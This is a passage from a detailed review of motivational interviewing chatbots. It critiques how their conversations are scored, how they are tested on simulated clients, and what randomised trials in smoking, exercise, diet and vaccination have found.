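But the psychiatrist's typical turn was 7 words long, while the models' ranged from 27 to 46. When one patient said that his father drank his liquor straight, the psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the experience had drawn a clear line for him about drinking. Gemini's reply is a good complex reflection. The psychiatrist's question kept the patient talking but scores nothing for reflection. Jha and colleagues warn that their result may partly be an artefact of the scoring, because a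 well-timed "yeah" earns no credit under the MITI.

Their results look much better than earlier ones. In a previous study, GPT-4o averaged 2.5 out of 5 on the MITI's technical rating and 2.7 on its relational rating in 45-minute conversations with actors. The best models in the Bengaluru study scored above 4. Jha and colleagues suggest that their more detailed prompt may explain some of the difference. Their models also had an easier task, because the models' replies never affected the rest of the conversation.

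Shenoi and colleagues had eighteen adults in Singapore talk to Aimi live. Each had three typed coaching sessions about exercise, one with Aimi, one with a human coach and one with a scripted chatbot. The human coach was a colleague with about ten hours of online training and a two-day refresher course. One MI expert coded all the transcripts.

| Median score | Aimi | Novice human coach | Scripted chatbot |
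| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent with MI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating of the coach, out of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

The three coaches did not differ on the consistency score, which mostly measures whether a coach avoids lecturing and confronting. A carefully written script can do that as well as a person. Aimi's lead in change talk is more interesting, but the participants were pretending to be inactive, and twelve of the eighteen already got the recommended amount of exercise. With the scripted chatbot, participants clicked on ready-made answers, so its developers had written the change talk.

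Aimi's reflections helped its scores but annoyed some participants. One man complained that it repeated his sentences all the time. Others asked for a suggestion and got another question. The human coach seemed warmer but typically took 38 seconds to reply, compared with 5 for Aimi, and one participant lost interest while waiting. The comparison is best treated as a pilot study because it had so few participants and the order of sessions was not properly random.

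### Testing on simulated clients

Since live testing is expensive, many developers have a second language model play the client, but these simulated clients tend to be too cooperative. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using 83 client profiles built from MIBot's conversations with real smokers. Each profile includes the person's background, reasons for quitting, obstacles and possible next steps. An ordinary simulated client has the whole profile from the start and can bring up any of it.

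Their stricter client starts with only the background. It reveals at most one further item per turn, and only in answer to a suitable question. It won't discuss next steps until it has voiced both sides of its ambivalence and its recent change talk clearly outweighs its sustain talk. If the counsellor keeps pressing for a plan too early, it ends the conversation.

Zhu and colleagues tested three counsellors on both kinds of client and counted how often the client discussed next steps and then committed to change. One had instructions to be confrontational, one used MIBot's prompt, and the third, a new counsellor called MI-Evoke, had additional guidance on evoking.

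| Conversations that ended in commitment | Ordinary simulated clients | Stricter simulated clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confrontational counsellor | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot's prompt | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

Favourable results from ordinary simulated clients are doubtful evidence of good MI, because a deliberately confrontational counsellor also passes with them 89% of the time. With the stricter clients, MIBot brought out 90% of the obstacles to quitting in their profiles but only 32% of the reasons to quit. If it does the same with real smokers, it is drawing out a lot of sustain talk, which predicts outcomes more strongly than change talk does.

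MI-Evoke's near-perfect score deserves less weight because, during each conversation, the simulator gave it signals about the client's state that a counsellor wouldn't get from a real person. The same model, GPT-5.2, also played every counsellor and every client and did the rating. When Zhu and colleagues had it check for invented facts, it found them in 47% of the stricter clients' statements, compared with 7% of real smokers' statements.

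Zhu and colleagues programmed the stricter clients to commit once change talk outweighs sustain talk, so the test can show whether a chatbot follows the theory of MI, but not whether the theory is right about people.

### What the scores miss

None of the three formulas accounts for the order in which things are said. If the chatbot had opened by telling Marta to delete the apps, its scores would be the same as long as the labels were the same. Zhu and colleagues argue that session totals don't capture the timing and content of what a counsellor does, and their results support this. With the stricter clients, MIBot made more reflections per question than MI-Evoke, and a larger share of its reflections were complex, yet it reached commitment about a quarter as often.

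The codes also can't measure whether a counsellor is sincere. "So nothing else could ever help you relax" is a reflection whether the counsellor believes it or hopes that Marta will object. In the published MIBot conversation, the smoker wondered how much money quitting would save. When MIBot asked what they might spend it on, they answered "home decor", but they said they had no particular plans for their home. MIBot's summary still said they had "a new sense of excitement" about their living space. A coder could accept this as a reflection, although the smoker had not said they were excited.

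The scores also don't show whether the target was the person's own. AutoMISC's instructions for coding the client's statements give quitting smoking as the target. If they gave the opposite target, change talk would be coded as sustain talk and vice versa, just as Marta's 60% would become 40% if the aim were to keep her shopping. A shop could build a chatbot that drew out customers' reasons for buying, define buying as the target, and get excellent scores. MIBot's target was benign, but the study deliberately included some smokers who did not think quitting was important, and the coder counted their change talk like anyone else's.

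People may not mean their change talk, either. Each smoker received £5.50 for the MIBot session, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answers they thought would get them paid. Near the end of the published conversation, MIBot asks how the smoker feels about walking more, and the smoker replies, "that would be good". The smoker may have been planning to walk more, or may just have wanted to finish the session.

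## What trials of these chatbots have found

To find out whether an MI chatbot changes behaviour, researchers have to follow people after the chat and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. Few studies of MI chatbots have done both. Two randomised trials in Hong Kong did. The trial on exercise and diet found improvements in behaviour, but its analysis leaves out more than a quarter of the participants. The trial on vaccination found no significant effect on its main outcome.

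### What human counsellors achieve

MI delivered by human counsellors, the benchmark for these chatbots, has smaller effects than its popularity suggests. *Motivational interviewing for substance use reduction*, a 2023 review by Schwenker and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical trials, covers 93 trials with 22,776 people. Compared with no treatment, MI reduced substance use by 0.48 standard deviations straight after counselling, 0.20 at short-term follow-up and 0.12 at medium-term follow-up. An effect of 0.20 means the average person who had MI did better than about 58% of those who had no treatment. At the longest follow-ups, the reviewers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Their certainty in these figures ranged from moderate to very low, and they found no clear effect on people's readiness to change.

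The results for smoking are worse. Another Cochrane review, *Motivational interviewing for smoking cessation* (Lindson and colleagues, 2019), pooled 37 trials with more than 15,000 smokers. People who had MI were 0.84 times as likely to quit as people who had no help, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.12. Adding MI to another treatment multiplied the chance of quitting by 1.07, and the margin of error again included no effect. The reviewers had low certainty in both results. People who had more intensive MI were 1.23 times as likely to quit as people who had less intensive MI. Even a chatbot that matched human counsellors might have no detectable effect on whether people quit.

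Detecting small effects also requires large trials. By the usual rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires the number of people in each group to be about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. That comes to 400 people per group for an effect of 0.20, and about 1,100 for an effect of 0.12.

Software has delivered versions of MI for a long time, though rarely as a real conversation. Borsari and colleagues cite a 2016 review of 41 studies of MI by technology. In 32, the program ran the whole intervention without a counsellor, and people exchanged text with a counsellor in real time in only 5. Newer chatbots are more responsive, but their conversations are often brief and always structured, according to Borsari and colleagues.

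### Exercise and diet in Hong Kong clinics

The strongest evidence that an MI chatbot can change behaviour comes from *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026), which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in May. The researchers recruited 627 adults aged 45 to 75 at three primary-care centres. All of them had high blood pressure or diabetes or were at risk of one or the other. Chance decided who got usual care alone and who also got 12 weeks with the chatbot. At the end of the 12 weeks, the chatbot group was ahead by:

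- 576 MET-minutes of physical activity a week
- 0.27 portions of fruit and vegetables a day
- 0.95 units of committed action, a psychologists' term for keeping up what serves one's goals when it gets difficult

A MET-minute is roughly the energy a person uses in a minute of sitting still, and a minute of walking counts as 3.3 MET-minutes on the trial's activity questionnaire. The gain in activity is therefore equivalent to about 25 extra minutes of walking a day, which adds up to around the weekly minimum the World Health Organization recommends. The gain in diet is two extra portions of fruit or vegetables a week. Perhaps the chatbot was much better at getting people to walk than at getting them to eat fruit and vegetables. People may also find it easier to overestimate how much they walk than how much fruit they eat.

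The chatbot seems to have been simple. BiotechHunter's *Health in Mobile for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a 90-day programme of short conversations with health messages and multiple-choice reflective questions. If that description is accurate, the developers wrote the change talk, and it isn't clear that people can persuade themselves by choosing statements that someone else wrote.

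The app also did things that have little to do with evoking. *教大研發手機程式助建立健康習慣* (陳, 2026), published in November 2026 on the Hong Kong news site METROHK, describes what appears to be the same app as an electronic health coach that encourages people to set very small health goals. Reminders, information and small goals might each get someone walking more. The control group received none of these from the app, so the trial can show whether the whole package works but can't separate out the effect of the MI.

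### Who is missing from the results

The researchers randomised 627 people and analysed 460, leaving 167 (27%) out of the main result. This was a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis. A full one keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never used the treatment.

If the missing participants came equally from both groups and the chatbot had no effect on them, the average gain in activity would fall from 576 to about 423 MET-minutes a week, which is still substantial.

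A less favourable possibility is that the two groups lost different kinds of people. Inactive people in the chatbot group may get tired of daily questions about exercise and drop out, while those in the control group aren't asked such questions. The chatbot group would then end up with fewer inactive people and look better even if the app had no effect. The bias could also run the other way if busy and active people were the first to lose patience with the app.

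The researchers found larger effects among people who used the chatbot as intended, and suggest a dose–response relationship, in which more use brings more benefit. But they didn't randomly assign people to different levels of use. People who complete 12 weeks of conversations on a phone are probably also more likely to keep up a walking routine, so one would expect this pattern even if the chatbot had no effect.

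### Self-report in an open trial

People in the trial knew whether they had the chatbot, and they reported their own activity and diet in questionnaires. Exaggerated answers would bias the comparison mainly if one group exaggerated more than the other. The chatbot group had spent three months answering the chatbot's questions about exercise and vegetables, and had learned which answers were considered good. They may therefore have exaggerated more, or paid more attention to walks they had always taken.

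The choice of control group may also have made the app look more effective than it was. According to the registry, people in the control group were on a waiting list for the app. People who expect help soon sometimes put off changing until it comes, as seems to have happened with Miller's drinker's check-up.

The researchers report that the effects had lasted at the nine-month follow-up, but the strength of that result also depends on the waiting list. The control group was due to get the app once the first group had finished. If they got it after 12 weeks, both groups had used the chatbot by nine months, so the follow-up no longer compared people who had used it with people who hadn't. If they waited the full nine months, the result is considerably stronger, and better than most human-delivered MI achieves.

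Blood pressure is harder to exaggerate. Among participants with high blood pressure, the researchers found a reduction of 5 mmHg in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings), which would be worthwhile if real. But they describe the subgroup analyses as exploratory, and such analyses tend to produce chance findings. Inactive participants, another subgroup, gained 537 MET-minutes a week. The researchers call this a strong effect in the abstract, although it is slightly smaller than the gain for all participants.

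Other chatbots have a mixed record on blood pressure. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management*, a review published in September 2026, covers nine studies, five of which reported blood pressure. In one, patients using the chatbot had a 13.5% higher probability of controlled blood pressure than those in usual care after six months, and 16% after a year. In two others, patients did no better than the control groups. In the fourth, blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg, which could easily have been due to chance. The fifth followed a single patient, whose blood pressure fell by 20 mmHg. The Hong Kong result is therefore plausible, but it needs a trial designed to test it.

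### The outcomes that bear on autonomy

If researchers publicly list their outcomes before a trial starts, readers can check that they didn't choose the most flattering ones afterwards. The Hong Kong trial began on 3 April 2023, but its registry entry first appeared 87 days later, on 29 June. The delay probably did little harm by itself, because even the first participants would not quite have finished the 90-day programme.

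The contents of the entry are more of a concern. A July 2023 copy, trials.co's *"Health in Mobile" for Community-dwelling Individuals With Chronic Diseases*, gives a target of 1,600 participants, 1,200 of them in the chatbot group, and lists twelve primary outcomes and no secondary ones. A primary outcome is supposed to be the main result a trial is judged on. If the treatment does nothing and the twelve outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 46%. The real figure would be lower because outcomes such as anxiety and depression overlap, but it would still be well above 5% unless the researchers corrected for testing so many outcomes.

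MedPath's *Health in Mobile*, a copy of the entry from after the trial had ended, has the same twelve outcomes. It gives the number of people enrolled as 461, which is one more than the number analysed and far fewer than the 627 randomised. The registered outcomes match the abstract only in part:

| Outcome | In the registry | In the abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical activity | Yes | Gain of 576 MET-minutes a week |
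| Fruit and vegetable intake | Yes, within a questionnaire on eating | Gain of 0.27 portions a day |
| Readiness to change | Yes, on two scales | Not mentioned |
| Autonomous and controlled motivation | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Mood, anxiety, depression, life satisfaction | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Committed action | No | Gain of 0.95 units |
| Blood pressure | No | Drop of 5 mmHg in one subgroup |

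An abstract has room for only a few results, so leaving out an outcome doesn't mean the trial found no effect on it. But researchers tend to put their best results in the abstract, and this one includes committed action, which wasn't a registered outcome.

The fourth row matters most for the claim that MI respects autonomy. The trial used the Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which has 15 items on why a person looks after their health. A chatbot that messages people every day for three months could increase autonomous motivation, where people walk more because they have come to value it, or controlled motivation, where they walk more because they feel watched. The activity figures would look the same in both cases. Very few chatbot trials collect the data to tell these apart, so a full account of this measure would be more useful here than another trial that counts steps.

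### Vaccination and trust in government

The other Hong Kong trial is smaller, and its results are less encouraging. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Yan Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Half spent about an hour a week for five weeks on an online course with a chatbot called Auricle, which asked them to reflect on what they had read and tried to draw out their motivation to get vaccinated. To unlock the next module, they had to finish the conversation and score over 80% on a quiz. The control group got weekly WhatsApp messages with links to government websites, and took their own quizzes.

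The table gives the average scores. On the hesitancy scale, a higher score means less hesitancy.

| Outcome and group | Before | After 5 weeks | 3 months later | 6 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitancy (10 to 50), chatbot | 30.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.0 |
| Hesitancy, control | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Readiness (0 to 10), chatbot | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Readiness, control | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
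| Trust in government information (0 to 100), chatbot | 40.7 | 55.6 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Trust, control | 42.0 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 |

The groups did not differ significantly on hesitancy, the primary outcome. The chatbot group improved by 1.6 points and the control group did not improve, but chance could easily produce that difference in a trial of this size. With 177 people, the trial had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, the size that human counsellors achieve with substance use.

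Readiness and trust rose more in the chatbot group, each by about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium effect. Both differences were barely significant, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.049 against a threshold of 0.05. Three months later neither difference was significant, and by six months the control group had nearly caught up on readiness.

Results that close to the threshold depend heavily on how the researchers handled their data. Yan Li and colleagues write that they removed the "30% top outliers" of the outcomes, which is puzzling because outliers are rare by definition, and 30% of all the values can't be rare. They may have meant the most extreme 30% of the values that a statistical check had flagged, which would be a much smaller number. Either way, removing a handful of people could move a p-value from 0.048 to 0.06. They report that a second analysis, using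 only people with complete data, supports their findings, but it doesn't test the effect of removing outliers.

They also describe the analysis as intention-to-treat, which would mean counting everyone assigned to each group, but say they counted only people who had finished at least two of the five modules. Participants completed about 76% of the required sessions in the chatbot group and 89% in the control group, so this rule could remove more people from one group than the other.

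79% of participants had already had three vaccine doses, and only five people had had none. Those who were vaccinated still counted as hesitant because the researchers included people who had been vaccinated only because the government, a school or an employer required it. By the time of the trial, the worst of the pandemic was over. One man said he would reconsider if the virus got worse and many people were dying. That is a reasoned position, and a chatbot that doesn't change it has not obviously failed. The researchers did not count vaccinations, so nobody knows whether greater readiness led to any.

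The rise in trust raises a different problem, because a Hong Kong government health fund paid for the study and the course's fifth module was about the government's efforts during the pandemic. Yan Li and colleagues think this module may explain the gain in trust. Greater trust may well be good for public health, but it also benefits the funder, and Miller and Rollnick rule out using MI for the provider's benefit. Many of these participants had also been vaccinated under orders from the same government. A person could reasonably want to discuss whether to have another dose without wanting a program to improve their opinion of the authorities.

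### What people tell the chatbot

At the end of its conversations, Auricle asked people to rate their readiness from 0 to 10. These ratings rose from 6.0 to 7.5 over the five weeks. On the researchers' questionnaire, which used the same scale, the same group averaged 2.7 before the course and 4.5 after it. People rated themselves about three points higher when the chatbot asked than they did on the questionnaire.

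Some of this gap may be real. A person who has just spent an hour on the benefits of vaccination may feel readier than when they fill in a form later. The people who dropped out may also have been the least ready, which would raise the average among those still chatting. But the gap appeared after the first conversation, and politeness or impatience could explain a good deal of it. One participant complained that the chatbot seemed "stuck in an infinite loop instead of finding the answers it wants". Someone who thinks a particular answer will end the conversation could give it whether or not it is true.

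Lundahl and Burke's warning about feigned agreement applies here too, so an operator can't safely judge a chatbot by the ratings it collects. From Auricle's figures alone, Yan Li and colleagues would have concluded that most of their hesitant participants were fairly keen.

### MIBot and the smokers' confidence

The study of MIBot, the fully generative chatbot from Toronto, had no control group. Ali and colleagues asked 106 smokers to rate themselves on the three readiness rulers before the conversation and again a week later. Their confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. They rated quitting as slightly more important, and their readiness did not change significantly.

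A gain of 1.7 points sounds impressive, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. The team had selected smokers with low confidence. Such ratings vary from day to day, so a group chosen for its low scores includes some people who were merely having a bad day. When they rate themselves again, their average moves back towards the ordinary level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and its expected size follows from a simple formula:

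expected second score = population average + r × (first score − population average)

Here r is the correlation between two ratings by the same people. Suppose smokers in general average 5, and ratings a week apart correlate at 0.7. We would then expect a group selected with an average of 2.8 to score 5 − 0.7 × 2.2, or about 3.5, a week later without talking to anyone. With a correlation of 0.5, we would expect 3.9. These inputs are invented, but they show that regression to the mean alone could account for a large part of the gain. It would account for less if the team selected people on one rating and used a second as the baseline, since much of the rebound would already have happened.

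A control group would have accounted for this, because its members would have rebounded too. In the vaccine trial, for example, readiness rose by 1.8 points in five weeks in the chatbot group, but it also rose by about 0.7 among people who received only links and quizzes. In a similar case from the hypertension review, users of a Japanese app lowered their systolic pressure from 138 to 135 mmHg, a significant drop, but the control group did about as well.

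Borsari and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a chatbot that only asked open questions raised smokers' belief that they could quit. Adding reflections written by a language model improved their readiness and made the chatbot seem more empathetic. If confidence rises without any reflections, this is also a reason to treat the gain among MIBot's users as weak evidence of how good its reflections were. A larger rise in one study than in another would not establish their quality either, because the studies recruited different smokers at different times.

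MIBot may still have helped. Thinking through a plan with a patient listener could easily make quitting seem more manageable, and a week is long enough for a passing good mood to wear off. But smokers can become more confident that they could quit without wanting to quit any more than before, and the small change in how important they rated quitting is consistent with that.

The controlled trials of MI chatbots tested ones with fixed structures. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the fully generative chatbot, which comes closest to a human counsellor, was tested without a control group. The study of Aimi made comparisons, but only with people who were role-playing.

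### Trials under way

The University of California, San Francisco, planned to recruit 440 smokers for a trial of TAMI, the chatbot that asks "What do you think you'll decide to do?" If half of them talk to TAMI, and its effect is as large as that of human counselling for substance use compared with no treatment, the trial will have a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

Borsari and colleagues ran a pilot in which 39 smokers received TAMI. The researchers report a usual-care group of 421, which may be a misprint for 42, since such an uneven split would be strange in a randomised pilot. They asked the TAMI group to complete at least 12 unsupervised sessions over six months. In interviews with nine of them, people liked the anonymity and regular reminders, but disliked the technical faults and the chatbot's misunderstandings.

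Before building TAMI, the team interviewed three smokers, who wanted it to check in on them without being pushy. In the pilot, users could choose to hear from it twice a week, weekly or every other week. The messages stopped once someone had decided to quit and received a referral. This is sensible, since a person who has found help doesn't need more persuading. But users could also say they had decided to quit just to stop the messages, so the researchers will need to check whether people who say this go on to quit.

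Two more recent projects concern habits that people often describe as addictions. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial covering internet gaming and social media, and it lists motivational interviewing among its keywords. *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a randomised trial with patients who had alcohol use disorder. The animated agent follows a dialogue tree and may not use MI in the strict sense, but the researchers measured craving and relapse as well as motivation for treatment.

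## Whether the method does better than other ways of talking

A trial against usual care, such as the Hong Kong one on exercise and diet, can show that a chatbot helps people, but not that MI is the reason. A chatbot that covered the same topics without using MI might have helped just as much.

Whatever people gain after talking to an MI chatbot has three possible parts:

gain = change that would have happened anyway + effect of talking about the habit at all + effect of the style

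Comparing the chatbot with usual care removes the first part but leaves the other two combined. To isolate the effect of style, researchers need two chatbots that ask about the same things for the same length of time and differ only in how they talk. But if both groups improve equally, researchers can't tell whether talking helped or whether the ratings would have risen anyway. To find out, they also need a third group that has no conversation, and none of the four experiments on style described here had one.

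### Scripted chatbots for smokers

He, Basar and colleagues (*Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, 2022) wrote two versions of a scripted chatbot called Roby and randomly assigned 153 smokers to one or the other. The smokers were mostly young and averaged about five cigarettes a day. Both versions asked about the person's smoking and, after a break of about five minutes, discussed reasons to quit.

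If someone said they smoked within five minutes of waking, the MI version reflected that cigarettes helped them start the day. The neutral version repeated the answer or said something like "Got it, let's move on". The MI version asked what would be good about not smoking, whereas the neutral version listed common reasons to quit. The MI version asked permission before giving information.

He and colleagues expected the MI version to seem more engaging and empathetic, and to build a stronger alliance, meaning a sense of working together towards agreed goals. They found no significant difference on any of these. Motivation to quit rose from 6.1 to 6.7 out of 10 across the whole sample, and the rise was practically the same with each version.

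One reason may be that people could hardly tell the versions apart. On a questionnaire about how closely Roby had behaved like an MI counsellor, the MI version averaged 3.72 out of 5 and the neutral version 3.50. For the next experiment, the team wrote a harsher version to compare with the MI one.

That experiment, reported in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024), compared MI with confrontational counselling among 229 smokers. The confrontational version of Roby expressed concern about how much people smoked, told them about the risks without first asking permission, and challenged excuses such as smoking only in company. It then advised them how to quit and asked them for a quit date. The MI version asked people what had helped them in earlier attempts to quit, or in something else difficult they had managed to do, and told those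 who weren't ready that the choice was theirs.

The table gives the average ratings at the end of each experiment, out of 5.

| Rating | MI, 2022 | Neutral, 2022 | MI, 2024 | Confrontational, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.40 | 3.14 |
| Alliance | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 3.22 |
| Empathy | 3.46 | 3.35 | 3.59 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction | Not measured | Not measured | 3.85 | 3.41 |

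People clearly preferred MI to confrontation, rating it about 0.6 standard deviations higher for empathy. The two MI versions got similar empathy ratings, and the neutral version's were only slightly lower. This suggests that people liked MI better mostly because it didn't confront them, and that its reflections added little. The evidence for this is weak, because the scripts and the smokers differed between the experiments.

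People preferred the MI version, but it did not clearly increase their intention to quit, which ended at 6.3 out of 10 with MI and 5.9 with confrontation. Their confidence that they could resist smoking was slightly higher with confrontation. Neither difference was statistically significant. Miller's 1993 trial with problem drinkers had a similar outcome.

Final scores are an imprecise way to compare the methods, though, because smokers differed so much before they started. He and colleagues also looked at how each person changed between the first and second sessions. Intention rose by 0.55 points with MI and 0.22 with confrontation (p = 0.007). They had not planned this analysis and ran it on six outcomes, but the result would still be just significant after correcting for six tests. It is the best sign in either experiment that MI itself motivates smokers. The advantage is a third of a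 point on a scale from 0 to 10, measured a few minutes after the conversation.

Even this may slightly overstate how well MI did. He and his colleagues left out people who didn't finish, 23% of those assigned to MI and 18% of those assigned to confrontation. The difference could be due to chance, but if the least motivated smokers tired of MI's open questions and dropped out, those who stayed would look more motivated.

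### Language models told to use the method

Roby's developers wrote all its words, so a weak result might reflect clumsy scripts. In *LLM-based conversational agents for behaviour change support*, Meyer and Elsweiler (2025) ran a randomised trial with GPT-4 instead. They describe the set-up in more detail in *You tell me* (Meyer and Elsweiler, 2024), which publishes 185 conversations with 164 German speakers. Participants chose to talk about eating better, living more sustainably or procrastinating less, and most chose procrastination.

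Each conversation had 12 turns. The scripted opening asked people to rate how ready they were to change and explain why they hadn't picked a higher or lower number. GPT-4 then wrote five turns. For the MI group, a program classified each message as change talk or sustain talk and chose a technique for GPT-4 to use, such as reframing. For the other group, GPT-4 received only the conversation so far. Conversations in both groups ended with a summary and a question about next steps.

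Meyer and Elsweiler conclude that short conversations with such chatbots increase readiness to change, and that using MI can "effectively mitigate potential harms". In their abstract, they attribute the increase to the conversations in general and say only that MI has the potential to make chatbots more effective. They don't say there that readiness rose more in the MI group, which would have been the trial's most important result, so the two versions probably did about equally well. The remark about harms most likely refers to the chatbots' replies, since users marked each one as helpful, unhelpful or harmful.

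The versions were also more alike than they sound. Plain GPT-4 took over after four turns of MI, including the readiness ruler, and language models tend to continue a conversation in the same style. The clearest difference may have been that the MI version was told not to give tips, which a fair number of its users disliked. One typed "You tell me" when the chatbot asked what their next step would be.

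The result most favourable to MI comes from *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025). Bak had found that language models had trouble with hesitant people, so her team built CounselLLM to fix this. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with a prompt that gave it a counsellor's role, background on MI and diet, and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions. The team recruited 26 adults who hoped to eat better within six months but had no plans to start in the next 30 days. Each talked to CounselLLM and to the same model without the prompt, for about ten minutes each, in varying order.

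People's intention to change immediately rose after both conversations, and rose significantly more after CounselLLM. Their knowledge about diet did not change, nor did their beliefs about its risks, benefits and difficulties. In the last third of the conversations, people talking to CounselLLM made 19 statements of commitment and none of sustain talk, while those talking to the plain model made 20 statements of sustain talk.

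This is what the theory of MI predicts, but the plain model was a weak comparison. Participants complained that it wrote long, technical paragraphs, lost track of the conversation and made them repeat themselves, so it may have done worse simply because it was tiresome to use. A chatbot instructed to be brief, friendly and attentive, but not to evoke change talk, would have been a fairer test. Each participant also used both chatbots while sharing their screen with a researcher, and many could presumably guess which one the team had built.

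CounselLLM also put more pressure on people than MI usually does. Its prompt told it to get people to reflect on the bad consequences of their habits, because language models tend to be too agreeable. It asked one participant how their sugar addiction fitted with the kind of person they wanted to be. The participant found this uncomfortable but said it pushed them to take the problem more seriously. So some of the gain in intention may have come from pressure, which a single rating of intention can't distinguish from autonomous motivation.

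### Taking the language model out

Two studies tested whether adding a language model improves an app that already has other features to help people change. Neither isolates the effect of MI, but they tracked behaviour for weeks, unlike any of the experiments on style.

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested an exercise app with 54 people for four weeks. For 26 people, the app included Beebo, a coach built on a language model that chose an MI strategy for each reply. The other 28 had the same app without the model. They answered the same reflective questions by typing into a box, made weekly plans from menus, and got reminders from templates. In both groups, a garden on the phone's lock screen grew as people completed their plans.

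Apple Watches recorded the activity, so people could not exaggerate it. Both groups became significantly more active than in the three months before, and the number of people getting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The group with Beebo had no clear advantage, though its members spent more than five times as long in the app. People in both groups said the plans, the garden and the notifications kept them going, rather than the chat.

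The group with Beebo reported enjoying exercise more, believing more strongly that it did them good, and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes in outlook may matter later, when people have to keep up a habit. That is plausible, but they ran no significance tests on the survey answers, and a four-week study is too short to show later effects. Some of the rise in activity may also have been seasonal rather than caused by either app, since the study took place in May and June and the baseline included late winter.

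The other study, *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned people to three versions of a chatbot that commented on their food diaries, and 81 completed the seven weeks. One version used templates, another had a small language model reword the templates for variety, and the third added counselling by a model that the team had trained on expert-checked examples. When someone described a struggle such as eating under stress, the counselling model reflected the problem back and checked that it had understood, then offered comfort and a more positive view, and asked permission before suggesting anything.

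The team compared how close each group came to its targets for calories and five nutrients. With three pairs of groups, that made 18 comparisons. One was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. Mood did not differ significantly either. People with the counselling version used the chatbot on more days than those with the basic one, but the counselling version also invited them to a session every Friday.

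Beforehand, crowd workers had preferred the reworded messages to the templates about 65% of the time. The reworded messages still did not lead to better eating, which is a reason to be careful about judging MI chatbots by the quality of their replies. But the counselling had obvious faults. It ignored the food diaries, and some people found its advice generic. One objected to a message suggesting that snacking can give the body energy, which is a reason to keep snacking. The model was Llama 3 8B, which was small even in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

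### Why the differences are so small

Several explanations fit these results, and they have different implications for MI.

The experiments may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and none could have ruled one out. By the rule of thumb used for the trials against usual care, a study with 75 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.46 standard deviations. That is more than twice the short-term effect of human MI on substance use compared with no treatment. Two chatbots that both discuss smoking should differ by less than that. With about 27 people in each group, as in Bloom and the diet study, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 0.77.

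The conversations were also short. Roby's two sessions in the later experiment took about 15 minutes in total, and He and colleagues point out that brief MI by people often has no detectable effect on smoking either. A reflection might matter more in the fifth conversation than the first, once someone has learned whether the chatbot responds to what they say. That would be worth testing, but it could also be used to excuse any null result from a short session.

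Participants volunteered, and most got money or course credits. Many were already fairly motivated. The smokers in the two Roby experiments started at 6.1 and 5.3 out of 10, and the GPT-4 users at 6.3. People who are already considering a change may respond to any sensible conversation, and some of Roby's users liked getting facts and direct advice. MI might do more for people who would reject a lecture, but they rarely volunteer to discuss their smoking with a chatbot.

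Any style may also feel gentler coming from a chatbot. One woman was reluctant to start because she expected Roby to tell her to quit, but she was pleasantly surprised that "it wasn't like that", even though she had been talking to the confrontational version. If people don't feel judged by software, confrontation provokes less reactance, and MI loses much of its advantage over it.

Any benefit may come simply from being asked questions, which is the explanation that would matter most for developers. Brown, Kumar and colleagues compared a questions-only MIBot with three versions that added reflections, in a total of 349 smokers, in *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*. The five questions began with what people liked most and least about smoking and ended with the steps they would need to take to change.

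| Change after one week, out of 10 | Questions only | Three versions with reflections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | +1.0 | +1.2, +1.3, +1.3 |
| Importance | +0.3 | +0.4, +0.3, +0.7 |
| Readiness | +0.4 | +0.1, +0.2, +0.4 |

Most of the gain in smokers' confidence came with questions alone, without any reflections. Brown and colleagues report a significant rise in readiness only for the most elaborate version, but readiness rose by the same amount with questions alone. That rise missed significance at least partly because only 52 people used the questions-only version. Right after the conversation, confidence had risen slightly more with questions alone than with reflections. The number of attempts to quit did not change significantly with any version. These figures can't establish whether reflections help, because the team tested the versions on different smokers in different weeks.

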